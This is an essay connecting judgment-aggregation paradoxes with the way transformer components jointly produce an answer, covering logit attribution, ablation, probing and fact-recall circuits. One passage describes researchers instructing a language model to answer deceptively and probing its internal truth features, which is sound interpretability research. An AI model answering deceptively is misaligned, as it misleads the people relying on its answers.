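# Judgment aggregation paradoxes and the responsibility of components for a neural network's decision

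## Votes on connected questions and the parts of a neural network

Judgment aggregation is the theory of combining several parties' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions into one set of judgments. It began in legal scholarship on courts with more than one judge, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists now also work on it. Its best-known finding is that a group can vote for an inconsistent set of judgments when each member's own judgments are consistent. Under some procedures, a group can even reach a verdict that every member rejects. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI language models, also produces one answer from the outputs of many parts, and that answer can be one that no single part's output supports. Researchers often explain a network's answer by assigning shares of responsibility for it to the parts. Both subjects bear on whether such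 an explanation can be correct when no single part supports the answer, but little published work connects them.

### Three judges and a contract

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if, and only if, the parties had a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give the judges these views:

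| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge here applies the law correctly. Judge X finds both a valid contract and a breach, while the other two judges each find a different element missing. But if the court takes a majority vote in each column, it declares that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable, which the law rules out. The court can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the two grounds and deriving liability from them, or by voting only on liability. The defendant is liable under the first method but not under the second. In most cases, as Kornhauser and Sager note, both methods give the same verdict.

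The inconsistency arises because judges X and Z form the majority for a valid contract, judges X and Y form the majority for a breach, and only judge X belongs to both. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, points out that the pattern extends to larger groups and to any number of grounds. Suppose liability also requires a loss to the plaintiff, and each judge rejects a different one of the three grounds. Each ground then wins by two votes to one, so a court that votes on the grounds must find the defendant liable, although all three judges think the defendant is not liable. This is a unanimous overruling, a collective decision that contradicts every member's verdict.

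The paradox can also arise when either ground alone would justify the verdict. In another of Pettit's examples, three employees agree to introduce a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that colleagues do their share of the work. One employee accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A majority therefore supports the clock, even though a majority rejects each of the grounds for it.

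### From the doctrinal paradox to a formal theory

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American legal theorists, named the puzzle the "doctrinal paradox", after the legal doctrine that ties the verdict to its grounds. Many works, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, trace it to Kornhauser and Sager's *Unpacking the Court* (1986). Mongin (2012) corrects the date in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, noting that the paradox first appeared in an article Kornhauser published alone in 1992 and became central in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). The 1986 article supports his account, since it addresses a related but different question. In it, Kornhauser and Sager held that a court is consistent if each of its judges decides consistently from case to case, but that the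 coherence of its law also depends on how far the judges agree about what coherence requires. Mongin adds that the contract case is a toy example, devised because the real cases its inventors had examined were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical.

The underlying pattern was known before it was named. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every voter ranks the three options consistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921 also discovered problems with the same structure as the contract case.

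The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond courts. In his main example, employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, which they will do only if the danger is serious and the measure would be effective. No legal doctrine binds them, yet their votes can split exactly as the judges' do. He therefore renamed the problem the "discursive dilemma". He chose "discursive" because it can arise in any group that judges on the basis of reasons, and "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a paradox in the strict sense. List and Pettit later proved a general impossibility theorem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, and *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) still dates the formal theory from that result.

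In Mongin's view, the change of name from "doctrinal paradox" to "discursive dilemma" came with a change of problem. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of reaching a verdict, so it requires a distinction between grounds and verdict. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction among the group's majority judgments, and it arises whether or not anyone treats some of the questions as grounds for the others.

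The *agenda* is the set of propositions that the members judge, together with their negations. If *v* stands for "the contract was valid", *b* for "the defendant breached it" and *d* for "the defendant is liable", the agenda contains *v*, *b*, *d*, not-*v*, not-*b* and not-*d*. A *judgment set* contains the propositions that one member accepts, so judge Z's is {*v*, not-*b*, not-*d*}. It is complete if it settles every question on the agenda, and consistent if everything in it can be true together, given the law. A *profile* lists the judgment sets of all the members, and an *aggregation rule* turns a profile into a judgment set for the group. A *premise* is a question that serves as a reason, here *v* or *b*, and the *conclusion* is the question whose answer the premises determine, here *d*. In this case, majority voting turns a profile of three complete and consistent judgment sets into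 {*v*, *b*, not-*d*}, which is complete but inconsistent.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

The transformer is the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. Its answer to a yes-or-no question depends on which of the two tokens "yes" and "no" scores higher.

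At each position in the text the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as a numerical code for the token at that position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, of which the language model GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of simple units known as neurons, transforms the information at each position separately. Every component computes an output from the current vector, and the network adds that output to the vector; in the jargon, the component "reads from" the vector and "writes to" it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and stress that it is simply a running sum:

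*h* = *e* + *o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₙ

Here *e* is the initial code, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the outputs of the components, and *h* is the vector after the last layer.

A linear readout then turns *h* into a score, or logit, for each token. The readout contains one fixed vector *u* per token, and the logit is the dot product of *u* and *h*: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The token with the highest logit wins. (Many deployed systems draw at random among the high-scoring tokens, which makes no difference to how the scores arise.) Because the readout is linear, the logit splits into one term per component:

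*u*·*h* = *u*·*e* + *u*·*o*₁ + *u*·*o*₂ + … + *u*·*o*ₙ

Each term is the direct contribution of one component to that token's score. The choice between two answers depends only on the gap between their logits. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) measures this gap by projecting the residual stream onto the difference between the two tokens' readout vectors. The gap splits into component contributions in the same way as a single token's score. If three components contribute 2, 0.5 and −1 to the gap between "yes" and "no", and the initial code contributes nothing, the gap is 1.5 and the network answers "yes".

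Normalisation complicates this arithmetic. Before the readout and the components use the vector, the network rescales it by a factor that depends on the whole sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, treats this factor as fixed for any one input. Under that assumption, it scales every contribution to the final score by the same proportion.

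A more serious complication is that the terms of the sum depend on one another, because later components compute their outputs from what earlier ones have added. Elhage and colleagues found a clear case in small models with two layers of attention heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, such a model predicts C. A head in the first layer adds to each position some information about the previous token, so the position of C contains information about B. A head in the second layer, at the final B, uses this information to locate C and raise its logit. The first head's direct contribution leaves out this effect through the second head.

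### Attribution, ablation, circuits and faithfulness

An attribution is a score for how much a component, or a part of the input, contributed to an output. The simplest kind for a transformer is direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as projecting the output of a single layer or head directly into the vocabulary. This gives the direct contributions above. Other methods also try to include effects that pass through later components.

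Ablation tests a component by replacing its output with a neutral value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, or with a value from a run on another input. The researcher then lets the rest of the computation proceed and measures the change in the result. Researchers call this "activation patching" when the replacement is a chosen reference value, most often the component's output on a contrasting input. Barez and colleagues define the effect as the score in the normal run minus the score in the altered run, so a positive effect means the component's actual output raised the score.

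A circuit is the part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour, such as the two heads that complete the sequence A B C A B. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) formally represents the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the contributions that pass between them as edges, and defines a circuit as any subset of the edges. Finding a good circuit is harder, and Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

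A faithful explanation correctly states how the network reached its decision, including what would have happened under the changes the explanation covers. Researchers who study circuits often use a narrower test: a circuit is faithful if it still reproduces the behaviour after they ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with other values. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT* that the result depends on the replacement value, and that a different choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

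### How a component differs from a voter

Unlike a judge, who has beliefs about the contract and can defend them, a component has no beliefs. It is a function from vectors to vectors, and treating its output as a vote is an observer's interpretation. A judge also answers the court's questions, while a component's output may not correspond to any question. The first head in the A B C example records which token preceded which, and would do so whatever the right continuation was. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons perform "memory management", erasing what other components added by adding its negative. Neurons often pose the opposite difficulty because a single one bears on too many questions. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so a neuron's role in one text is a poor guide to its role in another.

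Each judge could have decided the case alone, but the components of a network lack that independence. Training adjusts them together to improve the output of the whole network, not to make each component right by itself, so one component may regularly overshoot because another corrects it. Components' contributions also differ in size, whereas judges' votes count equally. The court has a fixed set of three judges, but a researcher can choose to divide the same network into layers, heads or single neurons, and may find a different pattern of agreement at each level.

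For these reasons, the comparison between a court and a network is mathematical, with the network corresponding to the court and its components to the judges. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List instead compares corporations with AI systems, treating both as whole agents that might bear responsibility for what they do.

The theorems can be applied wherever the form matches, because the mathematics doesn't involve beliefs. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) defines a paradox as a combination of an aggregation rule, a profile of ballots made up of zeros and ones, and a constraint that every ballot satisfies but the collective result does not. In the contract case, the ballots are (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), the majority result is (1,1,0), and the constraint is that the third entry is 1 exactly when the first two are both 1. The definition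 doesn't require the ballots to come from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that computer scientists study a problem of similar structure when they merge conflicting databases or the readings of several sensors.

Votes can have the paradoxical form without anything having gone wrong. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia chooses the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Lisa chooses the rib restaurant because she thinks its food is better. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but cares only about convenience, so she chooses the bistro, which is nearby. A majority thinks quality should decide, a majority thinks the rib restaurant has better food, and a majority wants the bistro. The friends should still go to the bistro, because a preference, unlike a judgment about a contract, does not have to meet an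 external standard. A network can likewise show this pattern while working as its designers hoped.

Before applying the definition to a network, an analyst must also specify which questions are at issue and what counts as a component's answer to them. A court does not need this step because judges vote yes or no and each judge's votes are consistent with the law, whereas a component outputs a vector that is not guaranteed to satisfy any constraint.

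## What it means for a component to disagree with the network

Anyone who claims that a network overruled its components must first define what counts as a component's answer. The definition matters because the main argument against explaining such cases by their components relies on the assumption that "against the decision" has one clear meaning.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue from three premises to a conclusion:

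1. An explanation in terms of components is faithful only if it reports what each component contributed to the decision.
2. In the cases at issue, every component is against the decision.
3. A list of parts that are all against a decision cannot explain why the network made it.
4. So in these cases no explanation in terms of components is faithful.

The court with three grounds for liability shows why the argument is appealing. If someone asks why the court held the defendant liable, telling them only that all three judges thought the defendant was not liable is accurate but makes the verdict more puzzling.

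The conclusion follows only if the explanation consists solely of the list. Premise 1 requires a faithful explanation to report the contributions, but it also allows the explanation to report how the network combined them.

Premise 1 assumes that each component makes a definite contribution. The mathematics of giving each component a single score tests that assumption, as do experiments that remove and restore components. Premise 2 depends on whether adding scores can select an answer that no component ranks first. Theorems on voting are also relevant to Premise 2 because they show how far changing the rule can prevent such results. So is the choice between voting on premises and voting on conclusions. Philosophical work on groups whose members all opposed the outcome is relevant to Premise 3, as are explanations that include the rule for combining contributions.

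### Four ways to measure disagreement

Take a choice between two answers, "true" and "false", and let *G* be the gap between their logits, "true" minus "false". As before, it splits into contributions:

*G* = *c* + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

Here *d*ᵢ is what component *i* adds to the gap, and the constant *c* is the part of the gap that comes from none of the listed components. The network answers "true" when *G* is positive.

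The gap is a better basis than a single logit because a component can raise both answers at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of components that boost both "Mary" and "John" when the network must choose between them. Such a component adds to the winner's logit without favouring it over the other name. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a positive contribution to the gap suggests that the component promotes the first token more than the second.

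Four measures of a component's position then suggest themselves:

- The *direct contribution* is *d*ᵢ itself. It goes against the decision if *d*ᵢ and *G* have opposite signs.
- The *decision alone* is the network's answer when component *i* keeps its output and all the others output zero. It depends on the sign of *c* + *d*ᵢ.
- The *own verdict* is the network's answer if every component writes what component *i* writes. It depends on the sign of *c* + *n*·*d*ᵢ.
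- The *decision without the component* is the network's answer when component *i* outputs zero. It depends on the sign of *G* − *d*ᵢ. If this answer differs from the network's actual one, the component is pivotal.

A component's own verdict is the closest equivalent to a judge's verdict. A court of three copies of judge Y would find the defendant not liable whether it voted on the grounds or on liability, so "not liable" is judge Y's verdict regardless of the procedure.

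These formulas assume that no component reads another's output. In a transformer, later components read the output of earlier ones, so a researcher has to run the network again to find its decision with only one component active or with that component removed. Barez and colleagues define graded versions of both tests. Their sufficiency score is the share of normal performance that remains when only the chosen components are active, and their necessity score is the share lost when the researcher ablates them.

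### A network that tests for divisibility by 6

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe a toy network that decides whether a whole number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2. A second adds 1 to the same score if the number is divisible by 3. A constant of 1.5 favours "false". (The paper prints the constant as a "-1.5 false logit", but the example works only if it counts in favour of "false".)

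They use the example to illustrate additive computation, in which several components with different outputs each push towards the right answer but produce it only when combined. They also report this pattern in how language models recall facts. They do not discuss disagreement, but their numbers are enough to calculate all four measures.

On the input 6, both components fire and the gap is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the network answers "true". The two components are in the same position, so one table serves for either:

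| Measure | Calculation | Result for either component |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | +1 | Towards "true" |
| Decision alone | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | "False" |
| Own verdict | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | "True" |
| Decision without it | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | "False", so it is pivotal |

The second and fourth calculations coincide because, with only two components, removing one leaves the other alone. With the gap as the measure of performance, each component has a sufficiency score of −1 and a necessity score of 2, so each is necessary for the network's answer but not sufficient to produce it.

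Premise 2 is therefore true of this network if "against the decision" means that the component alone would give the other answer. It is false if the phrase refers to the components' direct contributions or their own verdicts. The removal result is also evidence against the premise, because the answer "true" depends on both components.

The one measure that supports premise 2 is a poor measure of opposition because it doesn't distinguish a component that opposes a result from one that can't produce it alone. A component that wrote nothing would give "false" when alone, and so would the network with no components, because that answer comes from the constant.

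The problem is clearer on the input 4. Only the first component fires, the gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network correctly answers "false". The first component pushes towards "true" and its own verdict is "true", so it disagrees with the network on both of those measures. Yet alone it gives "false", which agrees with the network. The decision-alone measure therefore counts this component as disagreeing on 6, where it helped to produce the answer, and as agreeing on 4, where it pushed against the answer.

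### Whether the constant is a component

So far the constant has been part of the background, but an analyst could equally count it as a third component, since it also adds to the score. Testing a component alone then means setting the constant to zero as well. On the input 6, each divisibility component alone now gives a gap of 1 and the answer "true". The constant becomes the only component that disagrees with the network. It contributes −1.5 and gives "false" when alone and when copied, and removing it leaves the answer at "true" and increases the gap to 2. Premise 2 now fails on every measure, although the network has not changed.

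A third way to assign contributions is to subtract 0.75 from the output of each divisibility component and drop the constant. The network's gap stays the same for every number, but on the input 6 each component now outputs 0.25. Each alone gives "true", and setting either to zero leaves a gap of 0.25, so neither is pivotal any longer.

The problem is treating zero as neutral. If the analyst instead replaces a component's output with its output for a number that fails its test, the network's answer for 6 changes to "false" under either bookkeeping. Real networks have no privileged replacement value either, as Oskin observes in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026).

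Under two of the answers, the sum places some general limits on premise 2. If every term in the sum counts as a component, the direct contributions cannot all go against the decision, because terms that share a sign cannot add up to a total of the opposite sign. Own verdicts cannot all go against the decision even if the constant is not counted as a component. Each own verdict depends on the sign of *c* + *n*·*d*ᵢ, and the average of these quantities over all components is exactly *G*, so they cannot all have the opposite sign to *G*.

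This limit doesn't apply to the court that overrules all three of its judges, because that court takes a majority on each ground and then combines the results, instead of adding up scores for liability. The limit also doesn't always apply to a network that chooses among more than two answers.

In a transformer, the initial code of the current token plays much of the constant's role. Oskin trained a twelve-layer language model and set every component at the position of the prediction to zero, leaving only this code. The model still produced the same token in 12 per cent of the predictions he sampled. He excluded those cases from his search for the components that produce an answer, because no component could be credited with the answer. These are also the cases in which every component might push against the decision without changing it.

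### What direct contributions can misreport

The direct contribution is the easiest of the four measures to obtain, because it needs only one run of the network. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the sum of the contributions matched the gap between two labels with a mean error below 0.05 nats (the natural unit for logits) in each of two language models. Even when the total is correct, this measure can misplace the credit. The same paper notes that direct accounting credits the last component that wrote, whereas tracing the earlier steps credits the source of the information. The first head in the A B C example could therefore have a direct contribution of zero and appear to abstain.

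Reading a component through the final vocabulary can also hide what it passes to later components, because the middle layers largely work in other coordinates. Oskin compared what components in the middle of his model write with what the later components that read them respond to. The correlation, relative to a random control, was −0.02 when he scored the earlier component through the final vocabulary and the later one in its own layer's terms. It rose to 0.28 when he scored both in the later component's terms.

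Erasure also creates the opposite error, in which a component appears to vote when it does not. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied an attention head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads two layers later write the negative of this head's output, together removing about 90 per cent of it. Direct logit attribution nevertheless credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top" in the sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". When the researchers fed that head unrelated text instead, the credit hardly changed, so its apparent preference was largely independent of the sentence. This example of one head in one small model shows that the error can occur, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

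Treating the network's rescaling factor as fixed distorts the sizes of the contributions. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each attention head's output from the final vector in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and let the factor adjust. The effects on the correct token's logit calculated with a fixed factor differed from the measured ones by 49 per cent of the average measured effect. The error fell to zero after they replaced normalisation with a fixed linear step and briefly retrained the model. This distortion matters less for a choice between two tokens, because multiplying both scores by the same positive factor cannot change which is higher. Apart from a fixed offset that some models add, the rescaling therefore distorts how much a head matters but not which token would win without that head.

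A negative contribution is weak evidence that a component disagrees with the network, even when the contribution is measured accurately. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that the contributions pushing away from the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net push towards it. If these contributions were votes, almost every prediction would be a narrow win over heavy opposition.

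Oskin argues instead that most of the opposing mass is a by-product of how the network carries and organises information between layers. To test for real opposition, he compared pairs of contexts that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. If some components specifically opposed the losing token, removing them should make the network predict it. He found no such components. On at least 95 per cent of pairs, the losing token received a positive net push and lost because the winner received a larger one.

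A large positive contribution also does not show that a component can produce the decision when others are removed. In Oskin's twelve-layer model, a search found small sets of components, with a median size of eight, that reproduced the prediction with everything else at that position set to zero. The same number of components chosen for their high contributions did so on only 7 per cent of predictions. Because the remaining components recompute after a removal, the logit fell by only about half as much as the removed contributions predicted.

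Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) found a similar gap in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They scored attention heads by how much each one's output contributes to the answer when the model must infer it from a long text. Disabling the fifty highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its score on such questions from 0.401 to zero, but only two of the ten highest-scoring heads were also among the top ten by activation patching. They therefore sensibly treat the high scorers as important collectively, rather than individually. This result is awkward for premise 2, which needs a reliable verdict from each component separately.

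### Probes and the answers to other questions

Probing is a fifth way to read a component. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the network's internal activations. In the toy network, a probe on the first component's output could predict perfectly whether the number is divisible by 2. But that result concerns only a premise, and we can't infer a verdict on the conclusion from it, just as we can't infer from judge Y's finding of a breach that judge Y thought the defendant was not liable.

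A researcher could train the probe on the conclusion instead, but the result would depend on the training examples. Only one even number in three is divisible by 6. A probe given only the first component's output, and trained on whole numbers in their natural proportions, therefore does best by always answering "no", which is right for five numbers in six. If half of the training examples are instead multiples of 6 and the rest are spread evenly over the other numbers, five in seven of the even examples are multiples of 6, and the probe learns to answer "yes" whenever the component fires. The component's supposed verdict on the input 6 changes from "no" to "yes", although the component is the same.

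Even when a probe correctly detects a property, the network may not use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the total from the patches containing objects with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but replacing their activations could change the count, so probing alone would have identified the wrong layers as responsible. For example, when the researchers copied one object's activation from an image with two objects into the same place in an image with one, the network answered "two".

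In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in a case closer to a vote. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False", and examined a probe that reads truth from its activations. They split the activations into thousands of learned features and ranked them twice, by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the gap between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only two features appeared in the top sixteen of both rankings.

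Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the answer on 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it on 1 per cent. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so these features had mostly been pushing the model towards "True". The researchers had to remove the features to find this out, because the probe's weights did not reliably indicate which features the model used.

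## Added scores can pick an answer that no component ranks first

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that every component is against the decision. When a network decides by adding up its components' scores, this can happen, but only if there are three or more possible answers. If there are only two, at least one component's own verdict always agrees with the network's decision.

### Why it cannot happen with two answers

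The copied total of component *i* is *c* + *n*·*d*ᵢ, and its sign gives the component's own verdict. The copied totals add up to *n*·*c* + *n*·(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) = *n*·*G*, so their average is the gap *G*, and they cannot all have the opposite sign to *G*.

This rules out only cases where the network overrules all of its components. Suppose *c* is zero and three components contribute 3, −1 and −1. Their copied totals are 9, −3 and −3, the average is 1, and the network answers "true" although two of the three components' own verdicts are "false". A court that votes on liability alone could not do this, because all the judges' votes count equally.

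The proof assumes that the network reads its answer directly off the sum, and a nonlinear step after the sum can break it. It also assumes that equal outputs make equal contributions. That holds in a transformer, where every component's output passes through the same readout, but it can fail in an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose outputs a program combines. Some ensembles learn a weight for each model, and Kedziora (2024), in *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles*, points out that a negative weight can make the ensemble go against a unanimous preference, which can't happen if all the weights are positive. If two models score A above B by 1 and 4 points, and their weights are 1 and −0.5, the weighted gap is 1 − 2 = −1 and the ensemble picks B.

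The same averaging applies to any two answers on a longer list, so if every component's copied total ranks A above B, the network does too. The winning answer must therefore beat each rival in at least one component's copied total, but that component can be different for each rival.

### A compromise among three answers

Suppose a network with only two components has to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of". One component responds to the Colosseum and raises the scores of words connected with it. The other responds to "country of" and raises the scores of country names, especially Spain.

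| | Rome | Italy | Spain | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum component | 5 | 4 | 0 | Rome |
| Country component | 0 | 4 | 5 | Spain |
| Sum | 5 | 8 | 5 | Italy |

Italy wins although neither component ranks it first. Two copies of the Colosseum component would give Rome 10 and Italy 8, and two copies of the country component would give Spain 10 and Italy 8. The components' own verdicts are therefore Rome and Spain, and adding their scores is enough to produce a unanimous overruling.

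Premise 2 is therefore true of this network if "against the decision" refers to the components' own verdicts, or to what each would choose alone. By the removal test, however, both components are pivotal for Italy, because the answer would be Spain without the Colosseum component and Rome without the country component. The direct contributions depend on which rival Italy is compared with. The Colosseum component contributes −1 to the gap between Italy and Rome, its own first choice, but +4 to the gap between Italy and Spain. For the country component, whose first choice is Spain, these contributions are +4 and −1.

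In voting terms, Italy is a compromise candidate that would get no votes in an election that counted only first choices. The Borda count, which gives three candidates 2, 1 and 0 points according to their place in each voter's ranking, would produce a three-way tie here. A candidate whom nobody ranks first can't win a three-candidate Borda count outright, because it gets at most one point per voter, which is the average score. Italy wins in the network because the components' scores are unevenly spaced, with 4 much closer to 5 than to 0.

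The result depends on the sizes of the scores, so it can't be determined from the components' rankings alone, even if they are complete. If both components gave Italy 2 instead of 4, their rankings would stay the same but Italy would lose. Kedziora gives a similar example in which an ensemble averages the scores of three decision trees, which are simple classifiers. For one input, the averages are 0.400 for class 1 and 0.397 for class 2. For another, a single tree's score for class 2 rises from 0.34 to 0.36, which is still below that tree's score for class 1. The ensemble switches to class 2, although no tree has changed its ranking.

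He proves that some instability of this general kind is unavoidable. Suppose there are at least three labels, each model can produce any ranking of them, and no single model dictates the result. Then every method of combining the scores must sometimes break at least one of three rules:

- Removing labels that the ensemble would not have chosen must leave its choice unchanged.
- If every model scores one label above another, the ensemble must prefer it too.
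- The ensemble must not reverse its preference between two labels unless at least one model does.

Choosing the highest average satisfies the first two rules, so it must break the third. Kedziora also shows that the problem disappears in the limit if more training data leads all the models to the same correct ranking.

### How a language model recalls that the Colosseum is in Italy

The Colosseum prompt comes from Chughtai and colleagues, who gave the first detailed evidence that a pretrained language model recalls facts by adding up different kinds of partial support. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations such as "is in the country of" and "plays the sport of". They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens, and it usually ranked that answer first.

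Their definition of additive computation requires the components to reinforce one another on the correct answer. It allows the sum to pick that answer when no component ranks it first, but also covers cases where at least one component does.

To find out which words a head was using, they split its direct logit attribution by source token. They could do this because an attention head's output is a weighted sum with one term for each position it reads, so its contribution to a logit splits the same way. In the Colosseum prompt, part of a head's contribution comes from "The Colosseum" and part from "is in the country of". They classed a head as a subject head for a given relation if the part from the subject was on average more than ten times the part from the relation, as a relation head if the reverse held, and as mixed otherwise. They concede that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

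Subject heads raise the scores of facts about the subject, regardless of the question. For example, one raises "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type, almost regardless of the subject. When the prompt asked for the country of the Eiffel Tower, the most important relation head ranked "territory" first and "France" eleventh. The MLP layers behaved similarly. Their combined output ranked "Niger" first and did not place "France" in the top fifty. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation.

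The researchers left out several components that suppressed the right answer, and credited subject heads with 18 per cent of its logit, relation heads with 24, mixed heads with 27 and MLPs with 30. Removing the direct contribution of each of these four groups in turn raised the model's prediction error in all eight relations for which they give results, but by very different amounts. For a landmark's country, the error rose by 250 per cent without the subject heads and by 710 per cent without the relation heads. For an athlete's sport, it rose by only 17 per cent without the subject heads.

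The model's final ranking for the Colosseum looks like a compromise. Italy comes first, followed by Albania, which fits only the relation, and Rome, which fits only the subject.

Even so, the study reports no prompt on which every component ranked a wrong answer first. One mixed head scores Rome at 1.21 and Italy at 1.07, and the model's output goes against that ranking. But another head scores Italy at 1.26 and Rome at 0.94, and it ranks Italy above every other token. Adding the two heads' scores gives Italy 2.33 and Rome 2.14. The study does establish that components with different top-ranked answers jointly support the right one.

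Whether a component ranks the network's answer first also depends on how finely the researcher divides that component. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, one mixed head ranks "basketball" first. The part of the head's output that comes from the relation scores "games" slightly above "basketball", at 1.08 against 1.03, and adding the part that comes from his name reverses the order.

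Researchers often measure a component's contribution only by its effect on the gap between two candidate answers. This would hide a compromise, because with only two options, added scores cannot overrule a unanimous preference. Chughtai and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier work on sentences in which a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". Measuring the gap between the names can explain how the model picks the right one, but not why it answers with a name at all. Similarly, a component that raises the scores of all countries equally contributes nothing to the gap between Italy and Spain, although without it the answer might be Rome.

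Larger models may separate subject and relation less sharply. In Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often raised the score of the correct sport for a particular athlete while attending only to the words of the relation, because earlier heads had already moved information about the athlete to those words. When the researchers blocked that route, the most important relation head raised the same set of sports for every athlete. Components that share information this way are more likely to agree on the answer, so they are less likely to produce a compromise that none of them ranks first.

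### Joint support in arithmetic and two-step questions

Models also combine partial support when they do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range, so it cannot by itself identify the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as a particular remainder or a property of one of the inputs, and many of them also raise the logit of 158 slightly. These small increases add up until 158 has the highest logit.

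About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of a layer, were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts the rule covered fell from about 95 per cent by an average of only 29 percentage points, partly because other rules still supported the correct answer.

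In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect completions by the model, the incorrect ones had more relevant neurons on average but a slightly smaller total contribution to the correct answer's logit. Counting the neurons that supported the correct answer would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model was more likely to succeed on the prompts it got wrong.

A component can also rank the answer first but tied with other answers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that many of these neurons each deal with one digit position. One of them, for example, responds to results from 900 to 999, which all start with 9. Three components could each cover one digit position and add one point to every number with the right digit there. If the answer is 158, each component gives its top score to 158 and to many other numbers. Only 158 gets all three points, so adding the scores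 breaks the ties without contradicting any component's ranking.

Nikankin and colleagues do not establish whether any single neuron ranks 158 first, so their result could involve ties, compromises or both. Some of the neurons also pass information to later layers instead of raising particular numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still describes arithmetic as produced jointly by many specialised neurons.

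In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for its MLP layers out of 30 million features, learned units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how features raise or lower one another and the final answer on a given prompt. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, and "capital" features activating "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then jointly activate "say Austin", and the model answers "Austin".

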